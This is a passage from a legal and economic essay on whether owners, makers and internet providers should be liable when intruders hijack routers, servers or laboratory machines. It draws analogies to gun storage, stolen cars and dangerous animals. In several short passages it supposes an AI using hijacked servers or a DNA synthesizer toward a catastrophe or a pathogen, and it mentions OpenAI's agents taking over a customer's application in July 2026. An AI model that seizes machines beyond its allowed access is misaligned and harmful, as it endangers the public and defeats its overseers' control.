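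Suing more than one party is ordinary. Richard Posner criticizes Calabresi for treating lawsuits as contests between two people, when the victim of a drunk driver with defective tyres would sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. Lichtman and Posner want users to remain liable alongside providers, especially businesses and universities that can afford to pay. They also favour letting a victim collect the whole loss from whichever provider is easiest to sue and leaving the providers to divide it among themselves. The security expert Bruce Schneier likewise thinks that no one party should bear all the liability, whether it is the software company, the attacker or the owner of the attacked network (*Information Security and Externalities*, 2007).

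The objection is that shared responsibility can leave nobody with enough reason to act. Suppose the maker has already patched the router and the provider is deciding whether to quarantine it. If the provider owed the whole remaining loss of £1, it would spend £0.30 on quarantine to save £0.50. If it owed only a third of the loss, it would save about £0.17 and wouldn't quarantine the router. A negligence rule can avoid this problem because a provider that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether.

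Economists disagree about whether liability should be shared. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, writes that an earlier model by Varian gave all the liability to whoever could best manage the risk. In Lam's own model, a software company can spend money either on preventing attacks or on finding and fixing flaws later. Under full liability, the company spends too little on prevention and too much on fixes, partly because it ignores the trouble each fix causes its customers. Partial liability combined with a minimum security standard gives a better result.

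The standard seems useful for routers too, but partial liability doesn't fit them as well. In Lam's model, the customers suffer the damage, so bearing whatever the company doesn't pay gives them a reason to protect themselves. When somebody hijacks a router, the hospital bears the unpaid part, and the router's owner has the same incentive only if the law makes the owner pay it.

### Different equipment, different answers

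The maker of a household router should pay the largest share during the support period, and the internet provider should be liable if it ignores clear signs of infection. After support ends, the provider can find the infected routers and the household can replace them. Making the household pay for an attack would be harsh if no one had yet told it that its router was infected. If the provider owns and updates the router, it should also pay the owner's share.

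Buterin's rule makes much more sense for a data centre. Suppose an AI needs AI-grade servers to cause the £20 billion catastrophe, 10,000 are exposed, and the yearly chance is only 0.1 percent. The expected yearly loss is then £2,000 per server. An operator with 1,000 servers could hire a security engineer for £100,000 a year, or £100 per server. If the engineer halved the risk, the benefit would be ten times the cost. At the same 0.1 percent, replacing household routers would not quite be worthwhile, with £11 of benefit for £12 of cost. The operator, unlike the server's manufacturer, can also choose the passwords, decide what each account may do, and have staff read the logs.

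Liability for hijacked laboratory machines should be split between the owner and the maker. A laboratory can keep a DNA synthesizer off the public internet, but it usually can't rewrite the machine's software. The laboratory should therefore be liable for connecting the machine carelessly, and the maker for leaving a known flaw unfixed.

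## Whether the owner of a hijacked machine can already be sued

In the United States, the victim of an attack can already sue the owner of a hijacked machine for negligence, but it is uncertain whether the claim would succeed. Lawyers have argued since 2000 about downstream liability, meaning the owner's liability to the people attacked through the machine. No judgment up to 2020 seems to have made an owner pay for a denial-of-service attack.

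### The attacks of February 2000

On February 7, 2000, a flood of traffic took Yahoo offline for more than three hours. Attacks over the next two days disrupted eBay, Amazon, CNN and E*Trade, among others, and took down Buy.com on the day of its initial public offering. The attacker was a fifteen-year-old from a suburb of Montreal who called himself Mafiaboy. According to *Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough 2002), he was no computer genius, and he preferred to hijack university computers, which were often insecure and idle. Estimates of the damage went as high as $1.7 billion. A court sentenced him to eight months in juvenile detention and ordered him to donate $250 to charity.

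The universities had far more money than Mafiaboy, and people were soon discussing whether to sue owners like them. In March 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting some teeth in cybersecurity* reported that two investigators at the security firm Kroll had compared an insecure computer to an unfenced swimming pool, whose owner may be liable if a passing child falls in and drowns. Greg Gilliom, who ran a security software company, thought a stolen gun was the better comparison, and said that courts generally don't blame the gun's owner. Neither comparison fits well. The swimming pool rule protects a child who trespasses, whereas a hijacker trespasses and harms someone else. The owner of a stolen gun no longer has it, but the owner of a hijacked computer still does and can repair it.

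Lawyers then worked out the negligence claim in more detail. *Dealing with Liability Risks to Owners of Computers* (Bourque and Bell, 2000) set out arguments for both sides and advised companies to audit their security and buy insurance. *Stepping on the Digital Scale* (Kenneally, 2001) argued that responsibility should depend on how well each party could foresee and control the harm, which would put duties on software companies, internet providers, businesses with websites and, to some extent, ordinary users. Henderson and Yarbrough argued most firmly for a duty on owners. *Dangerous Waters* (Cook, 2004) reported that many scholars, major law firms and a National Research Council committee believed victims could sue.

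Later authors were more cautious. Sulkowski, in *Cyber-Extortion* (2007), thought a court might well hold an owner liable soon, but reported that practitioners doubted a victim could win at the time. Heverly, in *More Is Different* (2020), argued that owners with a lot of computing power should owe a duty and that most small owners should not. He called the outcome under existing law "uncertain at best".

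To see why, suppose an American architecture firm with twelve employees keeps an old server online. The firm hasn't installed a fix for a serious flaw, though the fix has been available for eight months, and its internet provider has emailed twice to warn that the server is behaving suspiciously. An intruder uses the server and 400 other machines to flood an online pharmacy's website with traffic, taking it down for a day. The firm's server sends 10 percent of the traffic. The pharmacy loses $500,000 in sales and sues the firm for negligence.

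### Whether the firm owed the pharmacy any care

The pharmacy first has to show that the firm owed it a duty of care. A judge decides this, so the case can end before an expensive trial if the judge finds that the firm owed no duty.

Henderson and Yarbrough see no good reason to treat carelessness online differently from carelessness on the road. They imagine a car whose tyre will burst within the hour if anybody kicks it. If people often kicked such tyres and bystanders got hurt, a driver who knew this would have to fix the car. They also rely on a draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that courts may follow or reject. Under the draft, a judge would only rarely find that a careless defendant owed no duty. Heverly points out that the final version omits the language they rely on.

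The firm would reply that it did nothing to the pharmacy and only failed to stop a criminal. American courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from third parties. Under the final *Restatement*, whether the firm owed the pharmacy a duty of care depends on how the judge describes what happened. If the firm created a risk by connecting an insecure server, it owed reasonable care. If it only failed to protect the pharmacy, the pharmacy needs an exception, such as a special relationship between the firm and either the pharmacy or the intruder, and Heverly finds none that clearly applies.

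The firm could also cite *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A passenger dropped a package of fireworks while railway staff were helping him onto a moving train. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway had not been negligent towards her, because a duty of care is owed to people whom the defendant could foresee harming and not to the world at large. Bourque and Bell expect owners to use this argument, and reply that attacks through hijacked computers have had so much publicity that harm to some website is easy to foresee, even if the owner can't guess which one.

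Some courts decide new questions of duty by weighing several factors. New Jersey courts consider the relationship between the parties, the nature of the risk, the defendant's ability to take care, and the public interest. The lack of any relationship would count against the pharmacy, but the provider's emails would help it a lot. In *Kubert v. Best*, a New Jersey appeals court said that someone who texts a driver can be liable for the resulting crash, but only if the sender knew, or had special reason to know, that the driver would read the message at the wheel. By analogy, a firm that had received two warnings would be in a much worse position than one that had received none.

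Heverly would look mainly at how much computing and network power the defendant contributed. He mentions 5, 10 or 20 percent of the computers in an attack as possible thresholds, but hesitates to choose one. The architecture firm supplied one machine in 401 but a tenth of the traffic, so the result could depend on whether the court counted machines or traffic. Households would mostly escape liability. Heverly reports that Edwards (2006), in *Dawn of the Death of Distributed Denial of Service*, also saw difficulties with putting a duty on home users.

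### What the firm should have done

If the firm owed a duty, the pharmacy must show that it fell short of reasonable care. The firm might point out that other small firms also install updates late. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand found tugboat owners negligent for having no working weather radios, although radios were not yet standard in the industry.

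Hand's later formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, and its answer here changes with small differences in the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose installing the fix costs $300 and there is a 1 percent yearly chance that somebody will use the server in an attack like this one. Counting only the firm's 10 percent share of the loss, the expected harm is $500, so skipping the fix was careless. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $250 and skipping the fix was not careless. Henderson and Yarbrough concede that the data for such calculations are lacking. The warnings matter too, because a server that is already behaving suspiciously is much more likely than the average one to be used in an attack.

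The pharmacy could also use written security standards as evidence. American health and finance laws require organizations to assess risks, control access and train staff. Sulkowski adds that the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against retailers that protected customer data poorly. But these rules protect the people whose data an organization holds, not people attacked through its computers. A court might use them as a guide to what is feasible without treating a violation as proof of negligence.

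Christopher Pierson, a lawyer whom Sulkowski consulted, thought defendants had the advantage because security practices varied widely. In *Guin v. Brazos* (2006), for example, a court did not find a lender negligent for letting an employee keep unencrypted customer data on a laptop, which a burglar stole from his home. The customer had shown only a greater risk of identity theft, so a victim with actual losses might have done better. Pierson expected claims to become easier to win as practices converged. The architecture firm would have trouble using varied practices as a defence anyway, since ignoring two warnings and going eight months without applying a fix is hard to justify under almost any standard.

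### The intruder's crime

The firm's next defence is that the intruder caused the loss. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), gasoline leaked from a railway tank car and a man's match ignited it. The court said the railway could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had started the fire deliberately.

Modern courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime that it should have foreseen, though they still disagree about car owners who leave the keys in the ignition. Heverly notes that the owner of a hijacked computer can keep using it harmlessly until the attacker acts. This helps the defence, but the same is true of a car with its keys inside. If attacks are common and the firm was warned, its argument that it could not have expected a crime seems weak. The pharmacy would still have to show that one server among 401 made a legal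 difference to the outcome.

Sulkowski's closest precedent is *AT&T v. Jiffy Lube* (1993). Somebody broke into the computerized telephone exchange of Jiffy Lube, a chain of car service centres, and used it to make more than $55,000 worth of calls. The court held Jiffy Lube liable for them. The case is of limited help to the pharmacy, because Jiffy Lube was AT&T's customer and the dispute was about its telephone bill, whereas the pharmacy has no account with the architecture firm.

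The outcome would be harder to predict if the intruder were an AI. *Watson* depends on the difference between a person's deliberate crime and a person's carelessness, and an AI pursuing a task does not clearly fit either category. A judge might treat its attack more like a fire that spreads from the defendant's land, which would help the victim. The firm would have a better argument if the harm were of an unexpected kind, because negligent defendants are generally liable only for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. Neglecting an office server creates an obvious risk to websites, but the firm could plausibly say that it had no reason to foresee an AI using the server to help design a pathogen. A laboratory that left a DNA synthesizer exposed would find that harder to argue.

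### Whether the pharmacy can recover lost sales

Even if the pharmacy wins every argument so far, it may not recover its $500,000. American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Judges worry that liability would have no clear limit, because one careless act can cost thousands of businesses money.

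Henderson and Yarbrough reply that an attack which keeps customers out is like blocking the door of a shop, and count this as physical harm. Heverly finds support in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), where a federal court accepted that automated visits to eBay's website could harm its servers by using up their capacity. But eBay was suing for trespass to property, and the company it sued had sent the visits deliberately. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar trespass claim over unwanted emails because Intel had not shown enough injury to its property. An attack that makes servers unusable is a stronger case than either, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply this reasoning to an owner who was only careless.

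The pharmacy's other option is to find a court that relaxes the rule. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak at a freight yard forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark Airport. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the airline sue for lost business even though none of its property was damaged, because the defendants had particular reason to expect harm to a group that included the airline. The pharmacy might still lose, because one website among millions is harder to identify in advance than an airline next to a freight yard.

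The rule against claims for purely financial loss matters much less for the catastrophes Buterin had in mind. If an AI used hijacked machines to kill people or destroy a power station, many victims would have physical injuries or damaged property. The rule mainly protects owners from claims over ordinary botnet attacks.

The pharmacy's own carelessness could reduce what it recovers. Bourque and Bell cite *Computer Tool & Engineering v. Northern States Power* (1990), where a power surge damaged a company's computer equipment. The company knew about the danger and had not installed an inexpensive protective device, so the jury could take the company's fault into account. According to Sulkowski, a claimant who is more than half to blame gets nothing in most American states. A website that could have bought protection against floods of traffic will probably face this argument, although that protection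 costs far more than a surge protector.

### What happened when victims tried

The lawsuit that came closest to testing these arguments was about a web address, not a hijacked computer. In June 2000, somebody redirected visitors from Nike.com to a protest site hosted by FirstNET, a Scottish company, whose servers struggled with the extra traffic. FirstNET said Nike had allowed this by choosing weak security for its address. Nike replied that it had already asked the company administering the address for more protection. FirstNET sued in Scotland, but Sulkowski says it reportedly withdrew the claim and paid some of Nike's legal costs.

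C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company with 90,000 customers, had more success by asking for something other than money. TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003) quotes an account of the case, which followed an attack on the company in February 2001. The owners of the servers involved said they were victims of a hacker too. The case never reached trial, but a judge temporarily ordered three servers offline until the owners could prove they had fixed the flaws. The same post describes a claim by the software company Exigent against a German university, after a thief apparently used one of the university's computers to steal Exigent's satellite software. That account was written soon after the claim began and doesn't give the outcome.

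Kitt Burden, a London solicitor, said in *Hackers' dupes could face legal threat* (Garside, 2001) that several clients had threatened to sue trading partners over security breaches or viruses. All of these disputes settled out of court, mainly because the parties wanted to avoid publicity. Trading partners often have contracts with each other, so the settlements are weak evidence of what a stranger could claim.

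In 2020, Heverly still described harm done through other people's computers as a situation that the law had not confronted before. The evidence for later years is thinner, but at least one large claimant sued a botnet's operators rather than the owners of the hijacked machines. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), Google sued the unnamed operators of the BadBox 2.0 botnet under computer crime and racketeering laws, and a federal judge in New York granted a temporary restraining order.

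Victims have good reasons not to sue owners. Henderson and Yarbrough suggest that companies fear bad publicity and worry that their own computers may be used in the next attack, making them defendants under a rule they helped establish. Blake Bell suggested to Sulkowski that the companies most worth suing may also be the best protected, which would leave victims to sue those least able to pay. Sulkowski also cites research by Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who point out that many states have restricted injury claims. They add that the law usually takes time to catch up with new technology, though that explanation is less convincing now than it was in 2007.

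### English law

English courts would probably be harder to persuade. They generally impose no duty to prevent a third party from doing harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow, vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, partly because it did not know about earlier attempts to start fires there.

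One of the judges, Lord Goff, thought an owner might be liable if he was known to store fireworks in an unlocked shed and trespassing boys set them off, burning down the house next door. A victim could compare an insecure server to the shed, though most servers are less obviously dangerous than fireworks. Lord Goff also thought an occupier could be liable for ignoring a fire risk that it knew trespassers had created, so the provider's two emails would matter in England as well.

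An English claimant would struggle to recover lost sales. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a cable and left a factory without electricity. The factory recovered £768 for the metal damaged in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from further work during the power cut. An online pharmacy whose servers survived the attack would have only the kind of loss that the factory could not recover.

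### What a statute would have to change

A legislature that wanted owners to be liable should first create a duty of care. It could provide that owners owe reasonable care to people whom an intruder might foreseeably harm through their machines, and that the intruder's crime is not by itself a defence. This would remove the largest uncertainty in the American cases and reverse the usual starting point in England. The legislature could also limit the duty to owners with more than a certain amount of computing power, as Heverly's argument suggests, which would cover data centres but exempt most households.

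To help victims like the pharmacy, the statute would need to allow claims for financial loss. A statute that covered only death, injury and property damage could leave the existing restriction in place.

It should also say what reasonable care requires. Under the draft that Henderson and Yarbrough used, a defendant who breaks a safety law without an excuse is negligent if the law was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. A legislature could therefore state that an existing security rule also protects people attacked through a regulated organization's machines. Breaking the rule without an excuse would then be enough to show negligence, and a small firm would know in advance what it had to do.

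Sulkowski would rather leave the standard to the courts, because written rules go out of date and can backfire. For example, an American law against junk email required senders to include an address where people could opt out, but replying also showed criminals that somebody was reading the account. But courts have had hardly any cases in two decades, and so little opportunity to develop a standard. A statute could set a general duty to fix known flaws promptly and let a regulator update the deadlines.

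## Choosing between fault and strict liability: firearms, cars and dangerous animals

A duty to fix known flaws would make owners liable only when they are at fault. A legislature could go further and make them strictly liable. Lawmakers and courts have already faced this choice with guns, cars and animals, all of which can injure strangers once the owner loses control of them. In the United States and Britain, they have mostly chosen fault for guns and cars and strict liability for dangerous animals.

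### How careful to be, and how much to own

The usual economic comparison comes from Steven Shavell, who in 1980 separated the decision about how carefully to do something from the decision about how much of it to do. Suppose a university department runs an old server that intruders could use against other people. Without precautions, the expected harm to outsiders is £1,000 a year. Precautions costing £200 would reduce it to £300. Under negligence, the department expects to pay £1,000 in damages if it skips the precautions and £200 for the precautions if it takes them. Under strict liability, it expects to pay £1,000 if it skips them and £500 if it takes them, made up of £200 for the precautions and £300 in damages. It therefore takes them under either rule.

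The choice of rule can affect whether the department keeps the server at all. If the server is worth £400 a year, the department keeps it under negligence, because it costs the department only £200. But the full cost, including the harm that remains, is £500, so society loses £100 a year. Under strict liability the department pays the full £500, so it switches the server off. It would keep a server worth £2,000 under either rule. This is a good argument for applying strict liability to old equipment that people leave plugged in out of habit. The argument is much weaker for home routers, because hardly any household would give up the internet to avoid a small expected bill.

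Richard Posner used similar reasoning as a judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. He rejected strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. He thought strict liability suited activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, if people could do them elsewhere or less often. By that test, negligence suits Mirai, since changing a device's password was enough to keep it out. A server with an unknown flaw is a better candidate for strict liability, since its operator can still take it offline.

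Negligence has an advantage when owners are too poor to pay in full. Suppose a household with £30,000 in savings has a 0.2 percent chance of contributing to a £2 million loss for which it alone would be liable. A £20 precaution reduces the chance to 0.15 percent, which is worth £1,000 to society. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the household only £15, because it can't lose more than its savings, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability and removes its entire expected payment of £60, so it spends the £20. With only £5,000 in savings, it would skip the precaution under either rule. Buterin wanted owners to pay for catastrophes, and the larger the loss, the more owners can't pay in full.

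Negligence also leaves some losses with the victims, which gives them a reason to protect themselves. But it works only if a court can tell who was careful. A court can check whether a firm installed an update, though it would struggle to decide whether the firm's staff read the server's logs attentively enough. Under strict liability, the firm benefits from having attentive staff without anyone having to prove that they were attentive.

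### Guns in the home and guns after a theft

American gun-storage laws, usually called child-access prevention laws, punish adults who leave a gun where a child can get it. Everytown Research & Policy's *Holding Gun Owners Accountable* describes Michigan's law, which came into force in February 2024. An adult who knows, or reasonably should know, that someone under 18 is likely to be present must keep the gun in a locked container, or unload it and lock it with a device that stops it from firing. If a child gets an unsecured gun and waves it around, prosecutors can charge the adult with a misdemeanour, or with a felony if the child fires it and wounds or kills someone.

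Michigan's law imposes liability for fault, and the precautions it requires are simple enough to print on a leaflet. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counted 34 unintentional shootings by children in Michigan between the law's start and the end of 2025. Prosecutors charged 28 adults, and by the end of January 2026 courts had convicted 22 of them. Most of those whose sentences are known received probation, and two went to prison.

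Parents have received much longer sentences after school shootings, for doing more than leaving a gun unlocked. In November 2021, a 15-year-old at Oxford High School in Michigan shot 11 people, killing four, with a handgun his father had bought for him days earlier. Michigan had no storage law yet, so prosecutors charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter. Juries convicted them in 2024, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years. In July 2026, a Georgia judge sentenced Colin Gray, whose son had killed four people at school, to 15 years (Levenson, Rosales and Sayers, 2026, *Father of Georgia school shooter sentenced to 15 years in prison*). Gray had given his son a rifle for Christmas, months after police questioned them about an online threat. Few owners of hijacked equipment will have done anything comparable, so the cases are useful mainly for showing how much weight prosecutors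 and juries give to warnings.

Owners are less likely to be liable when a stranger steals the gun. The highest court in Massachusetts held in *Jupin v. Kask* (2006) that a homeowner could owe a duty of care to a police officer shot with a gun taken from her house, because she had let a man with a history of violence and mental instability come and go freely. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), boys took a gun from an unlocked truck and one of them shot another. The Montana Supreme Court held that the gun's owner had a duty to store it safely, but did not hold him liable because he could not have foreseen what the boys did.

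Federal law also protects gun owners who take precautions. Since 2005, anyone who locks a handgun with a proper safety device has been immune from many civil claims if another person takes it without permission and misuses it. Server owners could have similar protection from suits by a hijacker's victims if they installed specified updates and required a login. Dishonest or lazy owners might do only what was specified, but owners would at least know what the protection required.

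### Whether storage laws save lives

Gun storage laws are the best available test of whether making owners answerable changes what they do. The research organization RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the fifth edition of its review of gun policies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that storage laws got RAND's highest rating for evidence that they reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people.

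A high rating means RAND is confident that the laws help, though they may help only a little. A study of state laws between 1980 and 2016, summarized in RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020), associated storage laws with 6 percent fewer firearm deaths and put the chance that they reduce deaths at 97 percent. Other researchers' estimates of the reduction range from 10 to 76 percent in the studies behind RAND's 2024 assessment, according to MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*.

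MacAllister and colleagues suspect that many of these figures are too high. They re-examined a study that found 13 percent fewer firearm suicides among adolescents in states with storage laws, but also about 9 percent fewer adolescent suicides by other methods, which locking up a gun shouldn't affect. Something else about those states may have reduced both. Dividing the first rate ratio, 0.87, by the second, 0.913, removes the shared reduction and leaves 0.95, a fall of about 5 percent. When they used adult firearm suicides as the comparison instead, the fall was 8 percent. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect.

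The correction goes too far if storage laws also protect some adults, or if fewer gun deaths lead to fewer imitative suicides. In *A National Evaluation of the Impact of Child Access Prevention Laws*, Athey, Nestadt and colleagues (2024) also found significant reductions in youth firearm suicides, and no evidence that young people had switched to other methods. The laws probably do save lives, but the single-digit estimates seem more plausible than the very large ones.

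One reason for a small effect is that many owners have never heard of the law. MacAllister and colleagues cite survey research in which about half of gun owners didn't know whether their state had a storage law, and owners in states with one were no more likely than others to lock up their guns. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,264 owners. After adjusting for other differences, it found that only owners in the states with the strictest laws were less likely to keep a gun loaded and unlocked.

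The wording of the duty seems to matter as well. In *Preventable tragedies*, Cannon, Reese and colleagues (2023) compared rates of unintentional shootings by children in states with different laws. Relative to states with no storage law, the rate was 72 percent lower where owners had to secure any gun not in their possession, 41 percent lower where the law applied if a child was likely to get the gun, and 24 percent lower where it applied only once a child had done so. The rate was no different where the law covered only intentional or reckless conduct. The researchers work for Everytown and say they can't establish causation. States willing to pass the strictest laws probably differ in other ways. In Michigan, shootings fell by 60 percent in 2025, to 10, but from a record 25 in 2024, when the law was already in force for most of the year. The 2025 figure is about 38 percent below the average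 of 16 a year since 2015.

Many gun owners don't know the rule, even though breaking it risks prison and their own children's lives. A household that might owe £100 to a distant hospital has far less reason to learn its obligations. A clear instruction, particularly one from the internet provider, would probably get more households to secure their routers than the threat of damages after an attack.

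### Keys left in the ignition

American courts once did not hold the owners of stolen cars liable for thieves' accidents. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in *Simon v. City Cab Co* (1935) that an owner could not be liable under any circumstances. It abandoned that position in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943). A driver had left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, which a local traffic ordinance prohibited, and an unknown person drove it away and injured somebody. The court held the truck's owner liable because the ordinance was meant to prevent this danger and, in the court's view, people who create such a risk should pay for it.

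The court soon allowed a negligence claim that didn't depend on the ordinance. In *Schaff v. R. W. Claxton, Inc* (1944), a delivery driver left his keys in a truck parked in a restaurant's private space, where the ordinance didn't apply, and the restaurant's employees drove the truck away and injured people. The judges let a jury decide whether leaving the keys was negligent. When the case came back to the court as *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff*, a dissenting judge called the *Ross* decision "unsound and erroneous".

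Many other American courts agree with the dissenter, on the ground that the thief's crime or bad driving caused the injury. The California Supreme Court gave a different reason in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Anyone who lends a car to a competent friend also creates some risk of bad driving, but doesn't have to pay for the friend's mistakes. The court saw no reason to treat someone injured by a thief better than someone injured by a friend. This reasoning works poorly for computers. A car thief usually wants the car and crashes it by accident, while people who build botnets usually want the machines to attack somebody, so the harm is much more closely connected to the owner's carelessness.

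California makes exceptions in special circumstances. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), a thief took a commercial truck that a company had allegedly left overnight in an open lot in a high-crime area, unlocked and with the key inside. The court held that these facts could create a duty to the person the thief injured. It had earlier recognized a duty in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), where joyriders started an unlocked bulldozer, couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was moving. Courts applying these cases to hijacked equipment would ask how much damage the machine can do and how likely somebody is to take it. A powerful server open to the internet is closer to the bulldozer than a home router is on both questions.

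Washington's later cases also limited liability. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a thief took a truck from a business lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later, south of Petersburg, Virginia. The court considered the crash too remote from the act of leaving the key in the ignition. Applied strictly, that reasoning would protect nearly every owner of a hijacked machine, since the attack may come months after the break-in and hit a victim on another continent. But distance matters little online, and a hijacker who waits six months is still using the access the owner left open.

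In *Roberts v. Lane*, which is closer to the problem of leaked passwords, the court found that a car owner who lost a set of keys had no duty to change the ignition lock. Unlike replacing a lock, which costs money, changing a leaked password takes a minute. A published credential also often identifies the account it opens, while someone who finds a lost key still has to find the car. Courts should therefore be much less willing to excuse an owner who knows about the leak.

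### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The makers of cars can also make them easy to steal. Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. After TikTok videos showed how to steal one in seconds, thefts rose sharply. Axios' *Columbus still pursuing lawsuit against Hyundai and Kia* (2025) puts the number in Columbus, Ohio, at about 10,000 in 2022 and 2023. Some of the stolen cars were in fatal crashes, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2025). The case resembles Mirai in that one design decision left millions of nearly identical products open to the same trick. (Hackers who take over a car remotely raise additional problems.)

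The main lawsuits were against the carmakers, and the claimants included the cars' owners. Carrier Management (2023) reported preliminary approval of a settlement with owners, worth an estimated $200 million and covering more than 9 million vehicles. Up to $145 million of that would go to drivers. Cities also sued over the cost of the thefts to the public. The City of New York (2023), for example, claimed negligence and public nuisance (interference with the public's safety or other common rights). The companies blamed an "unprecedented criminal social-media phenomenon" and lax policing, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Urge US Court to Reject Cities TikTok-Inspired Theft Lawsuits* (2023).

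The criminals' part in the harm has not defeated the cities' claims so far, but an Ohio statute has caused trouble for some of them. In June 2025 a divided federal appeals court let cities in Ohio and Wisconsin continue with negligence claims against Kia and Hyundai, accepting that the carmakers could owe them ordinary care (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims*, 2025). Earlier that month, the trial court had ruled in *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation* (2025) that Ohio law did not allow the Ohio cities' negligence and nuisance claims. The Wisconsin cities therefore seem to be in the stronger position, although they still have to prove their case. No city appears to have won a judgment yet.

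The attorneys general of many states got a repair sooner. Under a December 2025 settlement, Hyundai and Kia must offer free hardware for all affected cars, which they estimate could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The hardware is a zinc sleeve that stops thieves from breaking open the ignition. An earlier software fix had not been enough. Fortune (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after that fix.

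Owners have a year from the companies' notice to visit a dealer, and the repairs run until early 2027. Once an owner has been offered a free repair by letter, it is harder to blame the maker alone. The same would be true of a household that ignored an offer of a free replacement router. But until the letter arrived, a Kia driver who had locked the doors and taken the key had done everything a careful owner does, and so has a household that follows its router's manual.

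### Tigers and biting dogs

The law is hardest on people who keep dangerous animals. In the British case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which chased the dog and injured a performer. The elephant was tame and the circus had not been careless, but the circus had to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous.

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 makes keepers of dangerous species liable without fault. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. For other species, such as dogs and horses, a victim must show that the damage was likely or likely to be severe, that this was due to a characteristic that is unusual in the species or appears only at particular times or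 in particular circumstances, and that the keeper knew of the characteristic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses escaped from their field in a panic and collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three to two, although they had not been careless.

The Act's defences apply when the victim was wholly to blame, accepted the risk or, in some cases, was trespassing. They don't include the act of a third party. On the Act's wording, the owner of a tiger remains liable if an intruder opens the cage, which makes this the closest existing rule to Buterin's. Britain also requires private keepers of many dangerous wild animals to have a licence and liability insurance.

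American states differ on when a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite. In many, the owner is liable even for the first one. California's statute, for instance, covers people bitten in public or while lawfully on private property, whether or not the owner had reason to think the dog vicious. Other states keep some version of the traditional "one-bite" rule, which imposes strict liability only if the owner knows, or has reason to know, that the particular dog is dangerous. Strict liability is easier for owners to bear for a dog bite than it would be for a household's share of a catastrophe, because a bite rarely bankrupts anybody and home insurance often covers it.

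### Which precedent fits which equipment

The table compares typical owners. There are exceptions to almost every entry.

| Property | Knows of the danger | Controls it | Cheap precaution | Profits from the risk | Has insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Yes | Until theft | A lock | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Car with the key inside | Usually | Until theft | Taking the key | If used for business | Yes, but cover after a theft varies |
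| Tiger | Yes | Yes | None that removes the risk | Zoos and circuses do | Compulsory with a British licence |
| Home router | Rarely, before a warning | Partly, since others write its software | A new password, if that is the weakness | No | Rarely |
| Company server | Should know | Mostly | Updates and a login, for known flaws | Yes | Often, up to a limit |

The one-bite rule for dogs fits a household's router much better than the rule for tigers, because the household didn't choose something known to be dangerous and makes no money from it. A warning from the internet provider would count as the first bite. After that, the household knows that its router is dangerous and can disconnect or replace it. Even then, negligence seems fairer than the strict liability that follows a dog's first bite, because a household that has promptly done what the provider asked can do little more.

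A company server with no login is a good match for the truck in *Ross*. The owner usually profits from the server and can secure it cheaply, and a written rule could define the forbidden carelessness in advance, as the traffic ordinance did. The Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over in July 2026 is an example. But a hijacked server keeps doing its normal work, so its owner may not notice the hijacking as soon as a truck's owner would notice a theft. The duty therefore has to include some checking for intruders as well as securing the server, which is the equivalent of taking the key.

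The case for strict liability is strongest for large operators of AI-grade servers and laboratories whose machines could help make a pathogen. They know what they own, they earn money from it and they can buy at least some insurance. They can also limit the damage from unknown flaws by exposing fewer machines and separating them from each other, choices that a court would find hard to judge in a negligence case.

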